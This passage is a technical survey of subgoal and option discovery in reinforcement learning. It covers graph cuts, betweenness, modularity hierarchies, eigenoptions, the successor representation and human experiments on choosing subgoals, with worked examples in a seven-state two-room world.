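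In a two-room grid, L-Cut found one subgoal in each of 50 runs. It was the doorway in 34 runs and a cell next to it in the other 16. The agent using L-Cut learned the task much faster than agents that used single moves or options to randomly chosen states. L-Cut also improved early learning on the Taxi task, in which a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid must pick up a passenger and drop them off. It found about 12 subgoals per run, and 93 percent of them involved reaching the passenger's location or picking the passenger up.

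Relative novelty, which Şimşek and Barto introduced in 2004, needs no graph. After each move, the agent compares how often it has recently visited the states just before and just after a point on its path. In Şimşek's version, the novelty of a group of states is 1/√n, where n is the average number of recent visits to them, and relative novelty is the novelty of the later states divided by that of the earlier ones. If the agent has visited the last seven states nine times each and the next seven once each, the relative novelty is 1 divided by 1/3, or 3. A score above 2 counts as a hit, and the same decision rule then combines the hits. The method takes constant time per move. In the two-room test it found 2.4 subgoals per run on average, and the agent learned slightly more slowly than with L-Cut in later attempts.

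### Counting shortest paths

Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, argued that the doorway is useful because it lies between many starting points and destinations, and that cutting a graph measures this only indirectly. They proposed scoring each state v directly:

b(v) = Σ [σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ] × wₛₜ

The sum runs over all pairs of a start s and a destination t, where s, t and v are all different. σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σₛₜ(v) is the number that pass through v. If a pair has two shortest paths and only one passes through v, the pair contributes half its weight. When moves have different penalties, the shortest path is the one with the lowest total penalty. The weight wₛₜ measures how much the trip from s to t matters. If every weight is 1, the formula gives ordinary betweenness, which Freeman introduced in the 1970s for social networks.

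The seven-state world has 21 pairs of states, ignoring direction. D lies on the shortest path between any state in the left room and any state in the right, so it scores 3 × 3 = 9. L3 lies on the shortest path between L1 or L2 and any of D, R1, R2 and R3, so it scores 2 × 4 = 8. R1 also scores 8 by symmetry, and the other four states score 0. Şimşek and Barto choose as subgoals the local maxima, meaning states that score at least as high as all their immediate neighbours, and here only D qualifies.

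In a real grid, the cells beside a doorway often score slightly higher than the doorway itself, as both did in Şimşek and Barto's two-room grid. If each room has n states, the doorway lies between n × n pairs of states, and a cell next to it lies between at least (n − 1) × (n + 1), which is one fewer. But that cell can also lie on shortest paths that stay inside its room, and these can make up the difference. This doesn't happen in the toy world because every state in a room is one step from every other.

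### Weighting the paths by the tasks

Şimşek and Barto included the weights so that the score could reflect a reward function or a probability distribution over reward functions. This makes betweenness a measure of how often a state recurs across a family of tasks. Suppose each task is a trip from a start to a goal by a shortest path, and wₛₜ is the probability that the next trip is from s to t. Then b(v) is the probability that the next trip passes through v. If all 21 trips in the seven-state world are equally likely, the door's score is 9/21, or 0.43.

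The same map can give completely different scores for different task families. If we give weight only to pairs inside the left room, each trip is a single step and no shortest path passes through the door. D's score falls from 9 to 0, and the scores of L3 and R1 also fall to 0.

Now suppose that a fraction f of the tasks run from a random state in one room to a random state in the other, and the rest stay inside one room. D scores f, while L3 and R1 each score two thirds of f. D therefore still has the highest score when only one task in a hundred crosses between rooms. Its score is low because the door is rarely useful, but the door still becomes a subgoal because any local maximum is chosen, however low its score. Şimşek suggested letting an agent start options for higher-scoring subgoals from more states.

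Klissarov and colleagues describe the weight more narrowly, as the expected reward for going from s to t. Şimşek and Barto used unequal weights in only one experiment, on a single game, so they didn't test the score on a family of tasks in which some trips are more common than others.

### What the betweenness subgoals achieve

Şimşek and Barto computed betweenness in five environments.

| Environment | What the agent does | Local maxima of betweenness | Tasks |
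|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | moves through two rooms joined by a doorway | the cells on either side of the doorway | 100 random goals |
| Shortcut | moves through an open grid with one long-range link | the two ends of the link | 100 random goals |
| Playroom | uses an eye, a hand and a marker to operate objects such as a light switch, a music button and a bell | states from which it can change the light, the music or a toy monkey's mood | 100 random goals |
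| Taxi | collects and delivers passengers | passenger deliveries, the passenger's location, and two narrow points in the grid | one continuing task |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | plays against a fixed opponent | positions from which it can set up a fork | winning |

The subgoals in Playroom and Taxi are close to ones that researchers had designed by hand. In Tic-Tac-Toe, Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to paths that end in a win for the agent and 0 to all others. Apart from positions where the agent could win immediately, the states with peak scores were ten positions from which its next move could create a fork. A fork threatens to complete two rows at once, and the opponent can block only one. With equal weights, the subgoals would also have included forks for the opponent.

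They compared an agent that had only single moves with one that also had options to reach the subgoals. A third agent had as many options, available from as many states, but they led to randomly chosen subgoals. In Rooms, Shortcut and Playroom, the betweenness options greatly reduced the number of steps the agent needed over a series of attempts. Random options sometimes helped, but much less. The results were similar in Taxi. The Tic-Tac-Toe agent also learned faster with a single option that aimed for any of the ten positions, but that test had no random control. Şimşek found the same pattern after repeating the tests with 500 random goals and adding the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. In that puzzle, the highest-scoring subgoals prepare the agent to move the largest disk.

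The control with random subgoals matters because any long-range options can help an agent explore. An earlier report, *Betweenness Centrality as a Basis for Forming Skills* (Şimşek and Barto, 2007), found that random subgoals greatly improved learning in a grid of four rooms, though betweenness subgoals improved it more. Random subgoals did less well in Taxi.

These tests favoured betweenness in two ways. In the random-goal tests, the agent started in a random state and had to reach a random goal, which is the task family that equal path weights represent. The agent was also given fully trained options, so the comparison leaves out the experience it would have needed to map the environment and learn the options.

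### Why cutting the graph can miss a useful state

In the Shortcut grid, the long-range link provides the shortest route between many distant cells, so its ends have high betweenness. A cut of the whole grid misses them because the link isn't the only connection. Şimşek later tried a 400-state grid with two such links. By two standard measures of cut quality, the best cut was a horizontal line through the middle, which doesn't identify the ends of the links. L-Cut found at least one end of each link in all 100 runs, because it cuts only the parts of the graph that the agent has just visited.

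Tic-Tac-Toe causes a different problem. Each move adds a mark, so the agent can't return to an earlier position or wander around inside a region. The graph spreads out in rings from the empty board and doesn't divide into dense regions with a few links between them. A fork is valuable because many winning paths pass through it, but a cut that counts edges doesn't measure which paths win. Local graphs don't help either, because one game produces only a single chain of positions, with no branches to show which of them is useful to reach.

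Costs can also create a bottleneck that a cut doesn't detect. Şimşek and Barto tested an open grid in which some cells cost 0.001 per move and others cost 0.1. Every cell is connected to its neighbours, but two gaps in the high-cost cells act as doorways for an agent avoiding the high cost. L-Cut and relative novelty found almost nothing, while betweenness with move costs identified the gaps.

### What a full map costs

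Computing betweenness exactly requires the whole transition graph. For n states and m edges, it takes O(nm) time if all edges have equal weight and O(nm + n² log n) if the weights differ, with memory proportional to n + m. A grid has about four directed edges per state, so an equal-weight grid with 1,000 states needs on the order of 4 million steps, and one with a million states needs about 4 trillion. An agent in a large environment will also never visit most of the states, so it can't build the whole graph.

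Şimşek and Barto's incremental version avoids this by working from subgraphs. The agent repeatedly builds a small graph from its last 1,000 moves and finds the local maxima of betweenness on it. Each state on the graph gets a positive observation if it is a local maximum and a negative one if not. The agent accepts a state as a subgoal once it has at least 10 observations and at least 20 percent of them are positive. This process continues indefinitely. The agent only needs to know whether a state tends to have higher betweenness than its neighbours, not its exact betweenness.

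Şimşek checked the assumption behind this with 10,000 random walks of 1,000 steps in the 623-state grid of rooms. Each walk produced a graph with 159 states on average. The 14 cells beside the doorways were local maxima in more than 32 percent of the graphs that contained them, compared with less than 12 percent for most other states. The full decision rule found all 14 cells in all 100 runs and wrongly accepted fewer than one other state per run. On McGovern and Barto's two-room task, the state with the highest betweenness on the path of the first attempt was the doorway or a cell next to it in 774 of 1,000 runs. After the second attempt, this rose to 954 runs.

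The incremental method can't directly use path weights, because the agent can't tell from a short walk which starts and goals it will face later. The method treats all trips as equally important, so measuring use across a task family still requires the full map. Stolle and Precup's visit counts take the tasks into account without a map, but their agent has to learn a good solution to each task first. Eigenoptions don't need the full map either, because neural networks can estimate the required eigenvectors, as *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery* (2025) explains.

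### Regions within regions

Betweenness gives a flat list of subgoals, but a building has rooms, floors and wings, and an agent could use options at each scale. Evans and Şimşek (2023), in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, returned to dividing the graph into regions, using a measure called modularity:

modularity = Σ (eᵢ − ρaᵢ²)

The sum runs over the regions. For region i, eᵢ is the share of all edges with both ends inside it, and aᵢ is the share with at least one end inside it. The constant ρ controls how strongly the measure penalises large regions.

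If the seven-state world is divided into two regions, the left room and the door plus the right room, then e is 3/8 for the first region and 4/8 for the second, and a is 4/8 and 5/8. With ρ = 1, the modularity is about 0.23. Making the door its own region lowers it to 0.19, and putting all seven states in one region lowers it to 0. With ρ = 0.05, the value Evans and Şimşek used, the modularity is 0.95 for a single region and 0.84 for the two regions. Low values of ρ therefore favour merging regions.

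The Louvain algorithm searches for divisions with high modularity. It starts with each state in its own region and moves states between neighbouring regions until no move raises modularity. Each region then becomes a single node in a smaller graph, and the process repeats until modularity stops rising. Evans and Şimşek keep the division from each round as one level of a hierarchy, except those where the regions average fewer than four states. At every level, an option takes the agent from one region to a neighbouring one. Higher-level options call options from the level below, and the lowest-level options use single actions.

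In a grid of rooms, the lower levels of the hierarchy divide each room into smaller areas, the third level has one region per room, and the fourth merges two of the rooms. In the Towers of Hanoi, moving between the three top-level regions means moving the largest disk to another pole. The states that separate these regions are also the highest local maxima of betweenness. The two methods therefore share many bottlenecks, but the hierarchy also includes options for moving around inside a room, which betweenness doesn't provide.

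Evans and Şimşek compared their hierarchy with betweenness options, eigenoptions and three other methods that group states into regions, averaging over 40 runs. Their agent learned clearly faster than the others in five of six environments. In the sixth, the Towers of Hanoi, no method did much better than using single moves alone. In a two-floor office with 2,537 states, their agent learned much faster than the others, some of which, including the eigenoptions agent, didn't learn at all. The hierarchy grew slowly with the size of the environment, reaching eight levels in an office with a thousand floors and about a million states.

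All the methods in this comparison built their options from the complete graph and trained them beforehand, so the learning curves don't include the discovery stage. In the grid of rooms, Evans and Şimşek also tested an agent that started with an empty graph and revised its hierarchy five times during the first 5,000 moves. It learned only marginally more slowly than an agent that had the full map from the start. They expect the options to transfer to other tasks in the same environment, but left testing this to future work.

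Other researchers have found subgoals without building a transition graph. *Successor Options* (Ramesh, Tomar and Ravindran, 2019) uses learned predictions of which states the agent will visit next to look for landmark states in the middle of well-connected regions, rather than the bottlenecks between them. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) divides recorded observations into skills and works out a grammar for how the skills follow one another. Its higher-level options run lower-level ones in the order the grammar gives, so the hierarchy reflects the order of behaviour in the recordings rather than the layout of the environment.

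Methods that use a transition graph can also count one place as several subgoals, because each node is a complete description of the agent's situation. Şimşek's list of local maxima for Taxi contains 24 states, and the same square in the middle of the grid appears in four of them, each time with a different combination of passenger location and destination. An agent that treats these as separate subgoals has to learn to reach the same square four times. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) argues that most current option-discovery methods share this fault. According to the paper, aiming for an entire state makes an option harder to learn and less useful on new tasks, and an agent should identify the few features that matter for each subgoal. Evans and Şimşek suggest making each node of the graph a group of similar states, but they regard finding the right groups as an open problem.

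## What do eigenoptions seek, if not doorways?

Eigenoptions are based on the overall shape of the transition graph, while the methods described so far search it for particular places. A long corridor has one main direction, from end to end, and most transition graphs have several such directions, some long and some short. Each eigenoption takes the agent as far as possible in one of them. *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2017) introduced the method and observed that the first options it produces do not lead to doorways.

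### The graph Laplacian

The method finds the directions with a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

L = D − A

The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for each state, with a 1 where a single move connects two states and a 0 everywhere else. The degree matrix D has each state's number of neighbours on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It is unrelated to the door in the seven-state world, which is also labelled D.

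Suppose we give every state s a number, e[s], and think of it as the state's height. Multiplying L by this list of heights gives, for each state, the sum of the height differences between that state and its neighbours. L3 has three neighbours, so its result is 3e[L3] − e[L1] − e[L2] − e[door]. The heights form an eigenvector if every state's result is the same multiple of its own height. That multiple is the eigenvalue, λ, and it measures how rough the landscape is:

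λ = [sum over edges of (e[s] − e[s′])²] / [sum over states of e[s]²]

When neighbours have similar heights, λ is small and the eigenvector is smooth. The smoothest eigenvector has eigenvalue 0 and gives every state the same height, so it carries no information about the map. The heights in every other eigenvector add up to zero, so some states must be high and others low. The smoothest of these rises as gradually as the graph allows, which puts its highest and lowest states in parts of the graph that are hard to travel between.

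After the flat one, the two smoothest eigenvectors of the seven-state world are:

| Eigenvector | λ | L1 | L2 | L3 | Door | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right vector | 2 − √3 ≈ 0.27 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 | −0.73 | −1 | −1 |
| Door vector | 3 − √2 ≈ 1.59 | 1 | 1 | −0.59 | −2.83 | −0.59 | 1 | 1 |

We can check the left–right vector at L1, where the height differences add up to 2 × 1 − 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, which is 0.27 times L1's height of 1.

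The left–right vector is steepest at the door, where the height changes by 0.73 on each of the two edges. The height changes by 0.27 between L1 and L3 and not at all between L1 and L2. L-Cut uses the same kind of eigenvector to split the states into a high group and a low group, so it finds the boundary between them, whereas an eigenoption goes to the highest state.

### From heights to an option

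Machado, Bellemare and Bowling turn each eigenvector into a pseudo-reward, which they call an eigenpurpose. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives

r(s, s′) = e[s′] − e[s]

The agent gains reward by climbing and loses the same amount by descending. If it starts at R3 and follows the left–right vector, it earns 0.27 for moving to R1, 0.73 for the door, 0.73 for L3 and 0.27 for L1. The total before discounting is 2, the difference in height between L1 and R3. An eigenpurpose gives feedback on nearly every move, whereas the earlier go-to-the-door option gave a pseudo-reward only on arrival, so the eigenoption's policy is easier to learn.

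The agent also has a terminate action, which is worth 0. The option ends wherever no move can lead to a positive total reward, and it can start in every other state. With the left–right vector it ends at L1 or L2, because moving between them earns nothing and moving to L3 lowers the eigenvector's value. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so each one gives two options. Reversing the left–right vector produces an option that ends at R2 or R3. Both options take the agent through the door without stopping there.

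Reversing the door vector puts the door at the top, with a height of 2.83. The agent earns 1.59 for moving from L1 to L3 and 2.24 for moving from L3 to the door, where the option ends. This is the go-to-the-door option again, except that the agent can start it from either room. With its original sign, the vector gives the opposite option, in which the agent leaves the door and stops at L1, L2, R2 or R3.

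Rougher eigenvectors capture finer differences between states. For example, the heights (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) have eigenvalue 3 and differ only within the left room, and the option built from them ends at L1. L1 has a betweenness score of 0, so a method that selects subgoals by betweenness would never choose it.

### Why the option always stops somewhere

An option that never stopped would trap the agent. Machado and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the number of states is finite and the discount factor γ is below 1. Write h₀ for the agent's current height and h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on for its heights after each later move. The discounted total of the pseudo-rewards, (h₁ − h₀) + γ(h₂ − h₁) + γ²(h₃ − h₂) + …, rearranges to

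(1 − γ)(h₁ + γh₂ + γ²h₃ + …) − h₀

The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the first term is a weighted average of the later heights. At the highest state this average can't exceed h₀, so no policy has a positive total there and the option stops.

An option may also stop on a lower peak. The seven-state world has another eigenvector, with eigenvalue 3.73 and heights (1, 1, −2.73, 0, 2.73, −1, −1). R1 is the highest state, but an agent at L1 has to drop to L3 before it can climb to R1. With γ = 0.9, the trip is worth −3.73 + 0.9 × 2.73 + 0.81 × 2.73, or about 0.94, so the agent goes. With γ = 0.5, it is worth about −1.68, so the option stops at L1. The designer's choice of discount factor therefore affects how far the options reach.

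### Doorways come later

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling computed the eigenoptions of the four-room maze. The earliest lead to particular rooms, and the fifth is the first to end at the entrance to a doorway. They used a normalised form of the Laplacian that adjusts for each state's number of neighbours. In the seven-state world, this form changes the heights a little, but the door vector still has its extreme at the door.

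The door appears sooner in the seven-state world, in the eigenvector right after the left–right one. One eigenvector is enough to separate two rooms, while four rooms need about three, which is probably why doorways come later in the larger maze. In an open 10-by-10 grid without doorways, the eigenoptions go to the corners, and in an I-shaped maze they follow the corridors.

Machado and colleagues consider this an advantage. The method works where there are no meaningful bottlenecks and gives the agent options of different lengths. In the open grid, for example, the fourth eigenoption ends twice as often as the second. An agent whose only options lead to doorways tends to move from door to door and seldom reaches the corners. Adding doorway options to random exploration increased the average number of steps between two states.

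### What stands in for reward

Diverse density needs successful attempts, and betweenness can weight its paths by the tasks the agent expects, but eigenoptions use neither rewards nor successes. Machado and colleagues argue that this makes them useful for many tasks. Ignoring the reward keeps the method from favouring one task, but it doesn't guarantee that the options fit any particular task. If every task in the seven-state world ended at R1, a designer who kept only the smoothest eigenvectors would have no option that stops there, because only the two roughest of the seven give one.

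The test of this claim used the four-room maze, with the same 64 eigenoptions (32 eigenvectors with both signs) for every start and goal. Agents with eigenoptions did better than agents limited to single moves in almost every case. They also did better than agents with doorway options when the goal was far from a doorway, though doorway options were more competitive when the goal was close to one. This is good evidence that one set of eigenoptions can serve many goals in one maze, but the method had the complete map of the maze.

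Without a complete map, the eigenvectors also depend on the data, and therefore on the policy that collected it. The 2017 method uses only moves the agent has tried, and stores each distinct move once, however often the agent makes it. This works when every action has a single outcome, but if a move sometimes slips, the method gives a rare slip the same weight as the usual result.

### The successor representation

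*Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation*, by Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017), removes this limitation by replacing the Laplacian with the successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993. This is a table whose entry Ψ(s, s′) is the discounted number of times an agent starting at s can expect to visit s′ while following a given policy. If P is the matrix of that policy's transition probabilities and I is the identity matrix, then

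Ψ = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

The agent can learn the table one move at a time, just as it learns a value function. Frequent moves count more than rare ones in the table, so slips cause no difficulty, and the table also works when some moves can't be reversed.

If the policy moves uniformly at random, the successor representation and the normalised Laplacian have the same eigenvectors, apart from a scaling that depends on each state's number of neighbours. This is because Ψ is a function of P, so an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue μ is also an eigenvector of Ψ, with eigenvalue 1/(1 − γμ). In the seven-state world with γ = 0.9, the flat vector has an eigenvalue of 10, the left–right vector 4.79 and the door vector 1.26. The smoothest vectors have the largest eigenvalues of Ψ, which are easier to estimate from noisy data. Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues also trained a neural network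 to learn a version of this representation from raw pixels.

The equivalence holds only for the random policy. An agent that usually turns back at the door will learn a representation in which the two rooms are further apart. In *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) make the choice of policy explicit by fixing a reference policy. The eigenvectors approach those of a uniform random walk if the agent records only whether it has seen each move, but reflect its own exploration if it records how often.

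They used the eigenvectors to predict values and built no options. In a grid of 84 cells, the goal switched back and forth between two locations. Their agents kept nearly the maximum return after every switch, while two agents that learned with neural networks lost most of theirs. The walls didn't change, so the eigenvectors didn't either, and the agents had to learn only the new reward. This supports the idea that knowledge of an environment's shape can be reused, at least for two goals in one small grid.

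### Covering options and the discovery cycle

In 2019 Jinnai and colleagues proposed covering options, which use only the smoothest eigenvector that isn't flat. Machado, Barreto and colleagues compare them with eigenoptions in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021). A covering option can start only at the state where the eigenvector is lowest and ends where it is highest, with a pseudo-reward of 1 on arrival. A second option goes the other way. The method treats the pair as a new edge in the graph, recomputes the eigenvector and repeats. It aims to reduce the cover time, the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every state, and each round provably lowers an upper bound on it.

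In the seven-state world, the first pair might connect L1 and R3, though other choices are possible because L1 ties with L2 and R3 with R2. The new edge raises the smallest non-zero eigenvalue from 0.27 to 0.79, which means the graph is better connected. L2 and R2 are now the extremes, so the next pair connects them.

Machado, Barreto and colleagues present both methods as versions of one cycle, which they call representation-driven option discovery. The cycle is the general discovery loop with pseudo-rewards that come from a learned description of the environment, such as the successor representation. Each new option helps the agent collect transitions it couldn't easily reach before.

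The cycle is easiest to see when the agent knows only part of the map. Suppose it has explored the left room and reached the door but gone no further. Its graph has four states, and the smoothest vector that isn't flat gives them heights of −1 for L1 and L2, 0 for L3 and 2 for the door. The first eigenoption therefore leads to the door, at the edge of the explored area. From there the agent soon wanders into the right room. Once it has the full map, the same calculation produces the left–right vector, whose options run from deep in one room to deep in the other. A doorway can therefore be an eigenoption's target early in exploration and a place it passes through later.

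Machado and colleagues recount that Jinnai and colleagues showed the same effect in a pinball game. A random walk had trouble getting through the narrow passages. The first option took the ball to the edge of the region already visited, and in the next round the agent reached areas beyond it.

The cycle can also reinforce errors in the options, because the options determine which data the agent collects next. Kotamreddy and Machado (2025), in *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*, found that early errors in options learned this way can skew the agent's experience and stop it from exploring fully.

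### Putting reward back in

Because eigenoptions ignore reward, they take the shortest route to their targets even when it crosses regions with strongly negative reward. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the successor representation with the default representation, which comes from a neuroscience study by Piray and Daw. Both representations sum over all paths from one state to another, weighting each path by its probability under a fixed policy. The successor representation also multiplies each path's weight by γ for every step, while the default representation multiplies it by exp(total reward / c), where c is a positive constant and every nonterminal state has a negative reward.

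The test grids gave −1 for an ordinary step and −20 for a step onto a costly tile, so crossing one costly tile counts against a path as much as taking 20 ordinary steps. In the eigenvectors, the far side of a costly region is therefore distant, even when it is only a few moves away. If every state has the same negative reward, the two representations have identical eigenvectors.

Tse and colleagues ran the discovery cycle with each representation in four grids. The reward-aware agent avoided low-reward regions better but visited slightly fewer states, because it sometimes had to take detours. With Q-learning added, it also accumulated much more reward, because the other agent could reach the goal through a low-reward region and learn that path first.

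The reward-aware options are less general, however, because they suit tasks that share the same costly regions. Their representation can be reused directly only when the rewards at the end states change, whereas the successor representation can be reused when any reward changes. The exponentials can also cause numerical errors. With c = 1.3, which Tse and colleagues used in one set of experiments, a single costly tile multiplies a path's weight by about 0.0000002. All their experiments used tables with an entry for each state, so it is unclear whether the method works in larger environments.

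### How many eigenvectors does a task need?

*The Laplacian Keyboard* (Chandrasekar and Machado, 2026) examines which tasks a few eigenvectors are sufficient for, treating them as building blocks for reward functions. A weighted sum of all the eigenvectors can reproduce any reward exactly, but a weighted sum of only the k smoothest gives an approximation.

The table below shows two rewards in the seven-state world and the closest approximations we can build from the flat, left–right and door vectors.

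| State | Reward at R3 only | Approximation | Reward throughout the right room | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 |
| L3 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Door | 0 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.11 |
| R1 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.76 |
| R2 | 0 | 0.42 | 1 | 1.08 |
| R3 | 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 1.08 |

The approximation is fairly good when the whole right room has a reward. When only R3 has a reward, an agent following the approximation would go to the right room but have no reason to prefer R3 to R2.

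Chandrasekar and Machado prove a bound on the resulting error. Let v* be the best possible values under the true reward and vₖ* the best values under the approximation. Then in every state

|v* − vₖ*| ≤ ‖r‖_G / ((1 − γ)√λₖ)

Here λₖ is the largest eigenvalue among the vectors kept, and ‖r‖_G measures the roughness of the reward. This roughness is the square root of the sum of squared differences in reward between neighbouring states, each weighted by how likely the agent is to make that move. The bound holds because the discarded vectors are all at least as rough as the last one kept, so a smooth reward can't contain much of them. This limits the error in the reward, and an error of at most ε on each step adds up to at most ε/(1 − γ) in the value.

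The bound assumes that the reward varies smoothly over the state space, and it can be very loose. In the seven-state world, with the plain Laplacian and γ = 0.9, it allows an error of about 11 for the reward at R3, although no value in that task exceeds 1. For the reward throughout the right room, it allows about 8. The bound is still useful because it shrinks as the reward becomes smoother and as the agent keeps more eigenvectors. In the four-room maze, Chandrasekar and Machado found the actual error below the bound for all four rewards they tried, and smoother rewards had much smaller errors. The most common maze tasks put the goal in a single cell, which is a rough reward, so a few eigenvectors aren't enough for them.

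The Laplacian Keyboard works around this limit. The agent first learns k eigenvectors from data without rewards and trains a network that gives a policy for any weighted combination of them. For a new task, a top-level policy picks a set of weights, follows the resulting policy for a fixed number of steps and then picks again. The simpler alternative is to fit one set of weights to the reward and follow a single policy throughout. In a four-room example with five eigenvectors, the single policy never reached the goal, while a sequence of three policies, each lasting six steps, followed a nearly optimal route.

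They tested the method on simulated running and walking bodies, with four tasks for each of three bodies. With one eigenvector, the agent had only two policies, one for each sign, but switching between them more than doubled the score of a single fixed policy on several tasks. Many of those fixed policies scored very poorly, which inflates the relative gains. With 50 eigenvectors, the average gain was 72 percent for the two-legged walker, 26 percent for the four-legged body and zero for the cheetah.

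The agent with ten eigenvectors collected on average 1.3 to 2.9 times as much reward over the first 200,000 steps, depending on the body, as TD3, a standard algorithm that learned each task from scratch. The 200,000 steps don't include the data the agent used for pre-training.

The Keyboard also doesn't use the eigenoption's natural stopping point. In these tests, each policy ran for five steps whether or not it had reached a peak. Chandrasekar and Machado expect this to limit the quality of the options and think it is the main reason the agent sometimes did worse than a single fixed policy.

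## Which subgoals are worth having, and when do they slow an agent down?

The methods described so far rest on a hunch about which subgoals will help, such as going to doorways or to the far ends of the map, which their designers tested by measuring how quickly agents learned. Other researchers first defined what a good set of subgoals should achieve, then calculated which subgoals achieve it best.

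### The shortest description of many solutions

Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* that the best set of options is the one that encodes the optimal behaviour over a set of tasks in the fewest bits. Suppose the tasks are to take the shortest path from each state of a map to every other state. To write down a path, we record the agent's choice at every state along it. A choice among n moves takes log₂ n bits, so a choice between two takes 1 bit.

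An option can shorten this record because one choice replaces several moves. It also lengthens the record by adding an alternative to choose from wherever it can start, and by requiring some bits to describe its own policy. As in Thrun and Schwartz's description length, a shared policy counts only once.

In the seven-state world there are 42 trips if we count each direction separately. Without options, they take about 118 bits. Dividing the world at the door gives the agent two options, one that takes it from the left room to D and another that takes it from the rest of the world to L3. With these options, the total rises to about 126 bits because they add more bits than they save. If each room had ten states, all linked to one another, the same division would reduce the total from about 2,810 bits to about 2,290.

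Solway and colleagues express this objective as a problem of Bayesian model selection, which compares models by how well they account for some data. Each model is a set of options, and the data are the shortest paths. The evidence for a set is the fraction of the policies it allows that produce those paths. Shortening the code by one bit doubles this fraction, so the set with the shortest code also has the highest evidence. They prove that this set minimises the geometric mean of the number of guesses an agent needs to solve a task or subtask by trial and error. A few very hard tasks affect this mean less than they would an ordinary mean.

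The candidates came from dividing a map into connected regions and giving the agent an option for each way of leaving a region. In a grid with four rooms, the best division separated the rooms at the doorways. The average number of guesses ranged from 685 to 65,947 across the four divisions compared. In the Towers of Hanoi, the best division had three regions, one for each position of the largest disk.

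Compared with a learning agent that had only single moves, one with options to the doorways found the shortest path in the grid much faster, and one with options to the corners found it much more slowly.

This result gives a reason to use bottlenecks as subgoals, but it depends on the set of tasks. Solway and colleagues used every shortest-path trip, the same set of tasks that equal-weight betweenness represents. When several paths tied for shortest, the choice of path sometimes changed the best division by adding a region with a single state near the centre of a room. They avoided this by choosing paths that used each edge about as often as expected from its betweenness, which favours agreement between the two measures.

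### Do people choose the same subgoals?

Solway and colleagues then tested whether people divide up a new environment in the same way. In their first experiment, 40 participants learned the layout of a town with ten locations. They practised naming each location's three neighbours but never saw a map. The town had two halves joined by a single link. Before making deliveries between random locations, the participants chose a site for a bus stop that they could reach from anywhere in one step. After an adjustment for chance, they picked one of the two ends of the link as their first choice 4.4 times as often as the other locations.

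The best bus stop is the location with the shortest average trip to everywhere else, which doesn't have to be a bottleneck. The other experiments therefore didn't mention one:

- Ten participants learned a town with 19 locations and one bottleneck. When asked to name any location on the shortest path between two others, they tended to name the bottleneck.
- Another 21 participants judged whether a route between two locations would pass through a third. They answered faster when the third location was the bottleneck, whether the correct answer was yes or no.
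- In the Towers of Hanoi, 35 participants solved problems with two equally short solutions. One solution crossed one boundary between regions and the other crossed two. Seventeen participants took the single-boundary solution more often, and seven took the other more often.

These results fit the theory, but the samples were small and the bottlenecks were obvious. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) point out in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* that most theories predict the same subgoals in environments like these, so the experiments can't distinguish between them.

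### Counting the cost of planning

Correa and colleagues instead propose choosing the subgoals that minimize the length of the plan plus the time a search algorithm takes to find it, averaged over all trips. The planner can search for the goal directly, or search for a subgoal first and then continue from there. Subgoals can help even if the agent never reuses anything it has learned, because two short searches can take less time than one long one.

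The best subgoals depend on the search algorithm. Correa and colleagues considered iterative deepening, which tries every path of one step, then every path of two steps, and so on until it reaches the goal. In an open grid with the start and goal far apart, a subgoal at the midpoint reduced the computation this search needed. The subgoal also helped breadth-first search, which records the states it has already reached, but it made a random walk slower. A random walk often reaches the goal without passing through the midpoint, so requiring it to stop there adds steps. In the seven-state world, requiring a stop at D on the way from L1 to R3 would make no difference to a random walk, because every route goes through D.

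To compare the best subgoals for different planners with simpler rules, researchers scored every state as a possible subgoal in all 11,117 connected graphs with eight states. The best subgoals for iterative deepening agreed closely with betweenness. For a random walk, they agreed with the number of neighbours each state has. The best subgoals for breadth-first search didn't match any of the simpler rules closely. Betweenness is therefore a good approximation for iterative deepening, at least on very small graphs where all trips are equally likely and the planner has a single subgoal.

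They then tested people on 30 of these graphs. Of the 952 participants who finished, they kept the 806 who had learned to travel efficiently. Each participant made 30 trips between random locations. Between these were short trips to less-visited locations, so that the most visited locations would not automatically be the ones the theories predicted. The participants then answered questions about the subgoals they would use. The table shows how much better each theory predicted the answers than random choice did, as a likelihood-ratio statistic (higher is better).

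| Theory of how people choose | "Which location would you set as a subgoal?" | "Choose a location you would visit along the way" | "Which location would you use for instant teleportation?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Lowest planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Shortest code (Solway and colleagues) | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Number of visits to each location | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
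| Lowest planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Betweenness predicted the answers best on all three questions. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like it as a shortcut for finding subgoals that keep the computation needed for planning low. But participants probably did not compute betweenness exactly, so it is unclear how they reached their answers.

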